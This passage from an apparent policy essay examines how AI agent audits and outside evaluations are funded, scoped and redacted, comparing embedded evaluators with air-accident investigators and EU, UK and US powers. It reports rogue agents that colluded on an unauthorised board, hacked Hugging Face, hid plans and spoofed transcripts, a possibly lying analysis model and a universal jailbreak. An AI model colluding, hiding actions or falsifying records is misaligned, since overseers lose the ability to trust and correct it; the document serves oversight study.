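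AB 1405 is stronger on keeping evidence. The auditor must keep whatever it gave the client for ten years, along with any documentation needed to show the basis of its results. It is less clear whether this covers doubts that the auditor set aside. Suppose the auditor concludes that the manufacturer's payment controls worked, although a junior employee had questioned in a memo whether reviewers ever opened the invoices. The auditor could argue that it was free to delete the memo because it did not support the conclusion.

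The audit report must describe any material gaps in the evidence the auditor saw, but it goes to the client, and AB 1405 gives nobody else a right to it. The auditor's employees may report violations to the state without retaliation. A firm that breaks the rules can lose its registration, but only after notice and a chance to correct the violation. Complaints against licensed accountants go to the profession's existing board.

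A firm may not audit a system it designed or operated for the client. If the operator in the invoice case ran the alerts, another firm would have to audit whether they met state law. This reduces the self-review threat and gives the second firm a reason to ask for the reviewers' notes. An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the client for twelve months after an audit. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, so an auditor can sign a lenient report and apply to the client soon afterward.

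Illinois is the only one of the two states that makes developers submit to an audit, and its law gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may forbid the auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove anything, and may require it to read the documents on the premises. The law allows these restrictions only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, which are real concerns with unreleased models. The restrictions could still leave the auditor with a signed report and none of the evidence behind it. The audit provisions require the developer to keep the report but not the documents the auditor read, so five years later neither party might be able to show what the auditor had seen.

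California's ten-year rule might not fill this gap, because it applies to audits of compliance with "state law", which in a California statute most naturally means California law. The Illinois attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act, receives a redacted report. The audit covers only the Act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in a different section, so an auditor could find a developer compliant without looking for unreported incidents.

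*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty for a developer at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that must have an audit, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. These penalties apply to developers, not auditors, and Illinois does not license auditors, so it has no licence to revoke.

California may go further. Jefferson Public Radio reported that Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. If the state did both, evaluation would be mandatory, which it is not under SB 813, and auditors would have less freedom to decide what counts as an adequate audit.

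### Competition on speed and leniency

Scholl expects a market for verifiers to reward speed and low prices over careful testing. A developer wants its certificate quickly and cheaply. If one verifier asks for two more months of testing and another signs at once, the developer will choose the second, because both certificates have the same legal effect. Verifiers would then do only the minimum that the government demands.

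In many markets, buyers push for strict inspections. Someone buying a building, for example, wants a strict fire inspection because their building might burn. Scholl argues that buyers of AI may care less, because much of the harm could fall on other people and nobody can yet predict how large it will be. He compares verifiers to the credit rating agencies before the crash of 2008, whose penalties came years late and never threatened their survival. He also doubts that fines on auditors would be large enough, noting that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced one of $745,000. Governments have also avoided closing big accounting firms because so few are left.

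AI evaluators may already feel this pressure. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember who backed both of the state's new laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they must watch their words "because we want them to let us back in". Her secondhand account doesn't name the evaluators or show that any of them left out a finding, but it suggests that they worry about access as well as money. If so, a ban on result-based fees would not be enough, because a developer that pays a fixed fee can still hire someone else the next year.

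Defenders of regulatory markets can reply that the licence exists to prevent a race to the bottom. A verifier that wins clients by going easy on them will miss the government's targets and lose its licence, so only firms that meet the standard compete on price and method. This reply works where results come in quickly. If a verifier's clients process a million invoices a year, the state could tell within months whether they pay more forged invoices than other companies do.

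Judging verifiers by results works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a careful verifier and a careless one have ten clients each. Each client has a 1% chance of a disaster in any year under the careful verifier and a 2% chance under the careless one. The careful verifier then has a 61% chance of getting through five years without a disaster, and the careless one has a 36% chance. A state that judged the two by results would often renew both licences, and would learn the difference only after a disaster.

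For such risks the state would have to judge the work itself, using the verifier's records. It could order back-checks, in which a second auditor independently inspects a sample of the first one's work. Similarly, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 suggesting that companies give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. If several groups examine the same system, each takes a bigger risk by leaving something out. In DeAngelo's argument this raises the chance of exposure, which a licence alone doesn't do.

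The state could also assign verifiers instead of letting developers choose them, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did. Scholl objects that random assignment would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive better methods. That seems too strong, because the state could make verifiers compete on accuracy by giving more assignments to those whose findings hold up in back-checks. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, instead proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Anthropic has endorsed that idea.

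Scholl's objection is strongest where a certificate brings a large legal reward and the developer chooses who issues it, as in SB 813's first draft. The enacted version offers little reward, so developers have less reason to shop for a lenient verifier, or to hire any verifier.

### Insurers

An insurer that covers losses caused by agents could run the governance layer itself or choose the firm that does. Unlike a verifier that lives on fees, the insurer loses its own money if it misjudges the risk, so it has little to gain from a flattering report. If the policy covers payments to forgers, for example, the insurer wants to know before renewal whether reviewers are closing alerts without reading the invoices. If they are, it can raise the premium until the manufacturer hires more reviewers.

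After a loss, the insurer's interests change. Suppose the manufacturer's policy pays for fraud only if a second person approves every payment above $50,000. A record of the manufacturer's spending limit, which let the agent pay $400,000 alone, would defeat the claim, so the insurer would guard it. An email in which the insurer's own staff had accepted that limit could cost the insurer $400,000. If the insurer held the only copies, it would have a reason to keep the first and lose the second, so the manufacturer would need its own copies.

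An insurer also cares about losses only up to the policy limit. If the limit is $10 million, the insurer pays $10 million whether the agent does $10 million of damage or $1 billion.

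## A nonprofit evaluator working inside the company

A nonprofit that exists to protect the public has a reason to look at all the damage an agent might do, including damage above an insurer's policy limit. Since the summer of 2026, AI companies have let several such nonprofits work in their offices as embedded assessors, which are outside evaluators with access to a company's non-public models, data or staff. The assessors do the analysis and make the judgments, but the company still creates and keeps the records.

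Suppose the manufacturer in the invoice case lets a nonprofit place two fraud specialists in its purchasing office for six weeks, free of charge. Like any auditor, they can read the closed alerts. They can also sit beside a reviewer as she closes forty alerts in a morning and ask what she means by "known supplier".

### Why a nonprofit might report what others would hide

In DeAngelo's argument, an auditor hides a finding to keep the income from one client. A nonprofit evaluator that charges nothing has no such income to protect and no shareholders who would profit from keeping a client happy. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, comes close to this. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, it takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company. It relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic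 organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Specialist evaluators also know things that a general audit firm would have to learn. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

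A company that keeps some safety information secret has its own reason to invite independent evaluators in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. The public then has to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement if the evaluator has less to gain from a reassuring answer.

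There is some evidence that evaluators publish both favorable and unfavorable findings. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists past assessments in which the group reported low rates of covert deception and sabotage for one model, and a stronger capability to sabotage AI research in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex than in earlier models.

### Access, computing, donors and the next invitation

An evaluator that can't see unreleased models has little to publish and soon has little to show its donors. Access can therefore influence the evaluator as the fee does in DeAngelo's argument, because the company can take it away and the evaluator has a reason to avoid that. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who reviews them, which experts quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* regard as a threat to independence.

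Large models are expensive to test, so free computing is also a form of support. OpenAI is covering this cost for Transluce. METR has accepted similar help in the past. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, quotes METR's statement that AI companies had given it non-public access and computing credits. A company could make some tests unaffordable by stopping the credits, even though this would not cut anyone's salary.

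Donors also put pressure on evaluators. Apollo Research (2024) told its supporters that it was still looking for recurring seven-figure commitments from philanthropists, and that fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time. An AI company could fairly object that donors who give because they fear AI may prefer alarming findings, which would push an evaluator in the opposite direction from a client's fees. It could also point to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that the Hugging Face incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Like a fee, strong views don't make a finding wrong, but they are a reason to keep the underlying records where somebody else can check them.

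METR also depends on OpenAI to invite it back. OpenAI has "preliminarily agreed" to a second assessment by METR, but the two must still settle its scope. METR will be doing its first assessment while OpenAI decides how much to show it in the second.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is the best available test of what nonprofit evaluators do with embarrassing evidence. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days' work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, joined them under contract to METR. They took no payment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

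Their 91-page report of 26 August described how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* calls the report the most comprehensive account of the incident up to then, and credits it with revealing how the agents coordinated their plans and tried to keep them secret. The investigators were unpaid outsiders who depended on OpenAI for every record they read, but they still published findings that embarrassed the company.

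OpenAI decided what the evaluators could examine. Wijk and colleagues give the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published a day later under the same title, says OpenAI defined the incident itself as running from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's own report, published at the same time, covered about two months in 38 pages, but in less depth. The Medicare breach took place a week before the earliest date in scope, and OpenAI's security team already knew of it when the nonprofit's report came out. An investigator can therefore report honestly on the period it examines and still miss the company's most damaging records.

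For the reading they delegated to AI, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. The report calls a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time available. Wijk told reporters that the main fault of the AI analysis was that it was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' own reasoning. In the invoice case, a credulous tool might read in the purchasing agent's log that the supplier had confirmed its new bank details, and report this as fact.

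Lying would be worse than credulity. According to the report, as quoted by Mother Jones, the investigators noticed no specific case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but were "not confident" they "would have detected it if it occurred". Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but he thinks that will probably change with future models.

According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed, meaning falsified. Keeping every transcript untouched would not have solved this problem, because these were already false when they were recorded. An investigator has to compare transcripts with something the agent could not write to, such as the receiving server's own records, and six days is not long for that.

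The report is reassuring about redaction. It opens by stating that OpenAI removed no additional information that was important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Readers must take the investigators' word for what was important, but the investigators had no fee at stake and put their names to it.

### What METR may publish

The rules behind such statements have varied considerably. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed METR's report, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. Lucas Sato, answering questions about the report for METR, said the cuts covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions or the tone. He also defended the review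 as reasonable for a public report that was not meant to be "a robust formal oversight artifact".

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used a more formal procedure. Several AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

1. METR wrote a private report for each company.
2. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
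3. METR wrote the public report.

The companies therefore decided which of their evidence could appear in the report, while METR decided what to conclude from it. In the invoice case, this rule would let the manufacturer keep its spending limit out of the report. The evaluator could still write that the controls on large payments were inadequate, but a reader who doubted this would have no evidence to check.

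A company can also narrow the public record without redacting anything, by leaving evidence out of its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that the Anthropic report it reviewed relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used the models. METR tries to mark where such evidence informed its own conclusions, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

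The strictest terms applied to the test of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026. OpenAI escorted the two researchers on site and lent them devices that never left the building. It received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. They said they expected greater transparency in future. During the same weeks, METR's other team was preparing the Hugging Face report, with its open statement on redactions. METR and OpenAI had agreed to quite different rules for the two reports, so readers can't tell from METR's name on a report how much the company could remove.

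Custody of the evidence barely changed in any of these cases. If devices can't leave the building, the evaluator leaves with only its report and what its staff remember. If the company later deleted the transcripts, the evaluator could no longer prove its findings.

### The September pledges and three dismissals

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days later, describes what such access should allow. Evaluators would observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases them, and speak directly to employees. They could then report incidents and check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

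Conversations with employees matter because they can reveal practices that logs don't record. For example, a reviewer can tell an assessor that the team closes alerts on Fridays without reading them.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him in person that the reason was the way he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing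 the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI, however, says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, from the newsletter thezvi. The newsletter is sympathetic to the researchers but accepts that a company may have legal, ethical and practical reasons not to give details of a dismissal.

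Outsiders can't tell who is right from what the two sides have published. Either way, the dismissal discourages staff from sharing evidence. An employee who knows about an embarrassing record has now seen OpenAI dismiss METR's main contact, and doesn't know which conversation led to his dismissal. The three asked OpenAI's safety committees to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". They also asked the company to honour its September commitment to outside auditors. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with these recommendations. Whistleblower protection laws could reduce such fears more than a memo can.

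### What Anthropic arranged

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

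Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. Fixing them in advance is an important safeguard because the company has to choose the categories before it knows which findings it will dislike. METR can say publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks.

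These terms cover only METR. Anthropic has set up three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the first level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- At the second level they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute.
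- The third level adds employee-like access. METR is there.

Accenture, a consulting company, will also evaluate Anthropic's models through its AI business, Faculty. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. By Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A joint investment that large makes it harder for outsiders to be confident that Accenture meets these criteria. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

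In return for its access, METR's team works in isolation, even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, to prevent leaks. If one METR team saw a worrying pattern at Anthropic and another saw it at OpenAI, they might not be free to tell each other, so METR could lose the advantage that an audit firm gets from having many clients.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose or remove its examiners.

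### OpenAI's four agreements

The four assessors OpenAI named in November are not all nonprofits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying for more than $5 billion. According to the newsletter thezvi, Goodfire turned the offer down. The table draws on the announcements by Apollo Research and Transluce, OpenAI's post as quoted by thezvi, and press reports of Apollo's terms. A dash means a term is unconfirmed.

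| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Pay | — | METR takes no money from AI companies | None, but OpenAI covers computing | — |
| OpenAI's approval of the assessor's staff | — | — | Required; OpenAI can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest | — |
| Access | Agreed questions, models and periods; includes training data and some unreleased models | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents | The inner workings of models during training |
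| Contact with employees | Those OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | — | Researchers who can give context | — |
| Redaction | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | — | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no publication on internal-only models | — |
| Appeal | — | — | OpenAI's contact, then its executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board; Transluce can also go to the committee directly | — |
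| Who receives the report | The public gets two reports, with any redactions | — | The committee gets the full version and the public a redacted one | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Some of this access is valuable because it lets METR look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. METR will study OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, describes the programme as "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use", according to Boise State Public Radio.

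This is still much less than Altman promised in September. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which Anthropic's description of embedded evaluation treats as a central task. An assessor with that task could have asked in August why nobody had told Services Australia about the breach, while one studying a single training run would have had no reason to ask.

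OpenAI understandably worries that assessors working inside the company could carry its secrets to rivals. Anthropic shares that worry and responded by isolating METR's team and excluding a few kinds of material. OpenAI has mostly limited which questions the assessors may investigate, which protects its secrets but loses much more evidence than Anthropic's approach.

The rules on employees at least make clear what is allowed, which the dismissed researchers had wanted to know. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list. But a frightened employee is unlikely to report a problem to Apollo if Apollo must first tell OpenAI about the contact.

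### What OpenAI may remove from Apollo's reports

The three former employees say that these terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. Apollo says that OpenAI may not redact something simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both can be right, because the agreement gives OpenAI control at several points and the ban covers only OpenAI's motive for redacting.

Suppose Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes.

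OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo, for example to protect intellectual property. It has agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But if the reward code is a trade secret, OpenAI can withhold it even when it would also be embarrassing.

If Apollo does see the code and concludes that the code rewarded concealment, it can publish that conclusion. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out the lines that prove it, because they are confidential. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusion and the reader's ability to assess it.

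If Apollo learned of the problem from an engineer, it can publish what the engineer said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

So OpenAI may remove unfavourable evidence, provided that it has another reason for doing so. It will often have one, since nearly everything inside an AI company is confidential. A rule about motive is also hard to enforce from outside. Readers of a redacted page can't tell whether OpenAI was protecting its code or its reputation. Apollo may be able to tell, but it is allowed only to explain the effect of the cut, not to print the missing lines. The terms do protect the conclusion itself, which matters because OpenAI would have far more power if it could also delete a sentence such as "training rewarded concealment".

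Transluce's terms are more open to dispute, because OpenAI may ask Transluce to redact "non-public information", and an unfavourable finding is non-public until the report appears. Transluce has editorial control and can appeal, so it could resist such a broad reading. But everyone it would appeal to, apart from the board committee, is an OpenAI executive.

### AEF-1 and the right to describe the terms

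Evaluators have responded to these limits by insisting on the right to describe them. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers OpenAI's consent to it essential to the pilot. In October, METR proposed that AI companies allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, a standard on the minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, is an attempt to make such descriptions uniform. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions it worked under. Readers should be able to learn, for instance, that OpenAI approved the assessors' names. If evaluators at several companies documented their conditions in the same way, readers could see which company refused more access. A company that wants credit for openness might then grant access it would otherwise have refused.

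A voluntary standard for evaluators can't force a company to offer them better terms. An evaluator given poor conditions can disclose them and continue, or it can withhold its verdict. Apollo did the latter in February 2026, writing in its list of past assessments, "We declined to provide any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6." Anthropic still released the model that month.

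## A public body with legal powers

Apollo could decline to assess Claude Opus 4.6, but it had no power to delay the release. A legislature could give a public body that power, along with the power to order a company to hand over its logs by a fixed date and fine it for refusing. Taxes would pay for the work, so no client could take its fees elsewhere, and a parliament could call the body's head to explain why an inquiry had stalled.

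A regulator could give evaluators more time by setting the testing period itself and keeping a model off the market until it ended. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. The AEF-1 standard suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

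A public investigator could also help the accused purchasing clerk, who can't afford an auditor, by ordering the manufacturer to produce the agent's log.

### How air-accident investigators secure evidence

Air safety has the most developed system of this kind. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil air accidents. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. Congress separated the board from the transport department in the 1970s because it reasoned that the board would have to criticise other government agencies. One of those agencies is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and aircraft makers.

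The duty to preserve evidence begins before any investigator arrives. The federal rule *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records*, published in the eCFR, requires the airline to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and all records of the aircraft's operation, maintenance and crew until the board takes custody or releases them. Nobody may move the wreckage except to free people, prevent further damage or protect the public. The airline must also keep every internal document and memo about the accident until the board says otherwise.

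A similar rule for AI agents would have covered the three alerts and the reviewers' notes from the day the accountants discovered the forgery, as well as any later memo about who was to blame. But it could not have restored notes that the operator had already deleted under a ninety-day schedule.

The board takes the recorders to its own laboratory, so the airline no longer controls the most important evidence. It can subpoena documents and witnesses. Anyone who knowingly hides or removes part of a crashed aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison.

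Investigators still need the manufacturer's help, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, so the board invites organisations whose staff or products were involved to join the investigation as parties. These usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and the FAA takes part by right. Their engineers work under the board's lead investigator and see facts as they emerge. Parties can propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the cause. Parties can't send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or people claiming damages.

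A manufacturer that helps to investigate its own aircraft has an interest in the result. The board accepts this conflict of interest to get the manufacturer's expertise, and it can punish a party that abuses its position. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to the board's information about an accident on an Alaska Airlines flight because the company had discussed the investigation with reporters. In the forged invoice case, the agent's developer could join as a party to help investigators read the log, but it would not decide what the log proved.

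Federal law keeps the board's report, including its finding of cause, out of any lawsuit for damages over the accident. Lawyers can still use the investigators' factual reports. One reason for the rule is that companies and crews share more when the board's conclusions can't be used against them in court. Another is that a jury might simply adopt the board's opinion, even though the board doesn't follow a court's rules of evidence. The drawback is that injured people must prove the cause again with their own experts. Under the same rule, the real supplier in the invoice case could show a court the agent's log, but not the board's conclusion that overworked reviewers had caused the loss.

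The law also bars the board from publishing cockpit recordings. The board instead publishes a written transcript of the relevant parts, which makes it easier for pilots to accept being recorded. A similar limit on disclosure could make companies less reluctant to record what their agents and reviewers do.

### The lost recording of Alaska Airlines flight 1282

The cockpit recording of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 was lost despite these powers. On 5 January 2024 a panel filling an unused exit blew out of the Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries.

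The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound and recorded over anything older until somebody pulled a circuit breaker. Alaska's manual required the pilots to do this as soon as possible after securing the aircraft, but they didn't. A maintenance team went out to pull it, but the recorder had already erased the sound from the flight. "It was right at about the two-hour mark", the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said in Cyprus Mail's *No data captured on Alaska Airlines 737 cockpit voice recorder* (2024).

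The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), without the recording investigators could not determine whether anything besides the noise had caused such problems, so they didn't know whether to recommend changes to equipment, procedures or training. Nothing in the report suggests that anyone wanted the recording gone. It was lost because the equipment erased old sound unless a person intervened, and the people responsible were busy with an emergency.

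A second record was missing because workers never created it. Boeing's procedures required a removal record when they opened the panel at the factory, and no employee admitted to knowing who had opened it. The NTSB could still establish that four bolts were missing before the flight, because the metal around the bolt holes lacked the damage that bolts would have left. An AI purchasing agent leaves no such physical traces, so an investigator who found a gap in its log would have to look for other records, such as those of the bank or the email provider.

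The NTSB had been asking for longer recordings since 2018. It can only recommend changes, and the FAA decides whether to require them. Europe already required 25-hour recorders on large aircraft built from 2021. The FAA proposed the same length in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident, but only for new aircraft.

In May 2024 Congress required 25-hour cockpit voice recorders in airliners built from 16 May 2025. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) added this requirement to the agency's rules and extended it in stages to smaller new aircraft. Airlines must also refit existing airliners by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*. The aircraft in the accident is subject to the 2030 deadline.

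By June 2025 the NTSB had counted 22 investigations since October 2018 in which it had lost recordings this way. The FAA estimates the extra cost of a 25-hour recorder at no more than $5,209. An investigator can know which evidence keeps disappearing, and how little it would cost a company to keep it, and still wait more than seven years for the regulator to act.

Twenty-five hours of recording is enough for a flight, because an airline usually knows within a day that something went wrong. It would be too short for AI agents, because their failures can take much longer to discover. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach in its own records, and the manufacturer took four months to discover the forged invoice.

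### Who can demand records from an AI company

No public body has powers over AI companies comparable to the NTSB's over airlines. Of the four arrangements below, only the first lets officials demand anything.

| | Can officials demand records? | What if the company refuses? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes, from providers of general-purpose models | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; in serious cases, limits on selling the model |
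| UK AI Security Institute | No, it must ask | The institute can publish what it was unable to check |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No, it must ask | It has no penalty to impose |
| White House Accord | No; companies promise to work with an outside auditor | No legal penalty |

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models, which most agents run on, on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes how the office can escalate. It first sends a company a binding request for specific information by a set deadline. If the reply isn't enough, the office can run its own tests on the model and then order the company to fix problems. It can also fine a company for a misleading answer.

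The European Commission sent the first requests in late August, some of them about safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI received questions about incidents involving their agents. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what the companies report.

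Its right to enter company premises is narrower. The amendments of July 2026 allow on-site inspections, but according to Mondaq, inspections and interviews are limited to AI systems that the office supervises, such as a product that a developer builds on its own model. An official who wanted to know how a developer had trained the underlying model would have to start with a written request.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted the requests. Most of those incidents happened while companies were training or testing models. A commission official told Punto Informatico that the office won't apply the rules to testing unless a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover unreleased models at all. Even on the official's reading, the Act would be hard to apply to the Medicare breach, because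 the agent attacked an Australian website.

The office also has to know what to ask for. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, in The Indian Express, quotes an official who said that both companies had told the commission about the incidents before the public heard of them. That notice was useful, but it came from the companies the commission supervises. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure channel through which people who work with AI providers can also report violations. An employee could use it to name a record that the office would not have thought to request.

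Staffing is another limit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A company with 50 petabytes of agent activity records could answer a broad request honestly and still send more than the office could read.

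### Testing by invitation in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute has considerable technical skill but no legal right to see a model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that showed both. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of getting past a model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testing confirmed this. The institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

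Transformer acknowledges that the safeguards may well have worked and that OpenAI had other defences, such as watching for suspicious requests and banning accounts. But the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix was good enough. A body with the power to hold back the release could have tested the final version first.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with companies, which can ignore its findings. American prosecutors and state attorneys general can compel records under ordinary law, as California's attorney general did when he subpoenaed OpenAI, but they usually act after something has gone wrong.

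The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, added no power to demand records. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, calls it voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a partisan outlet, quotes much of the text, in which each company promises to:

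1. monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't break into other systems;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them too;
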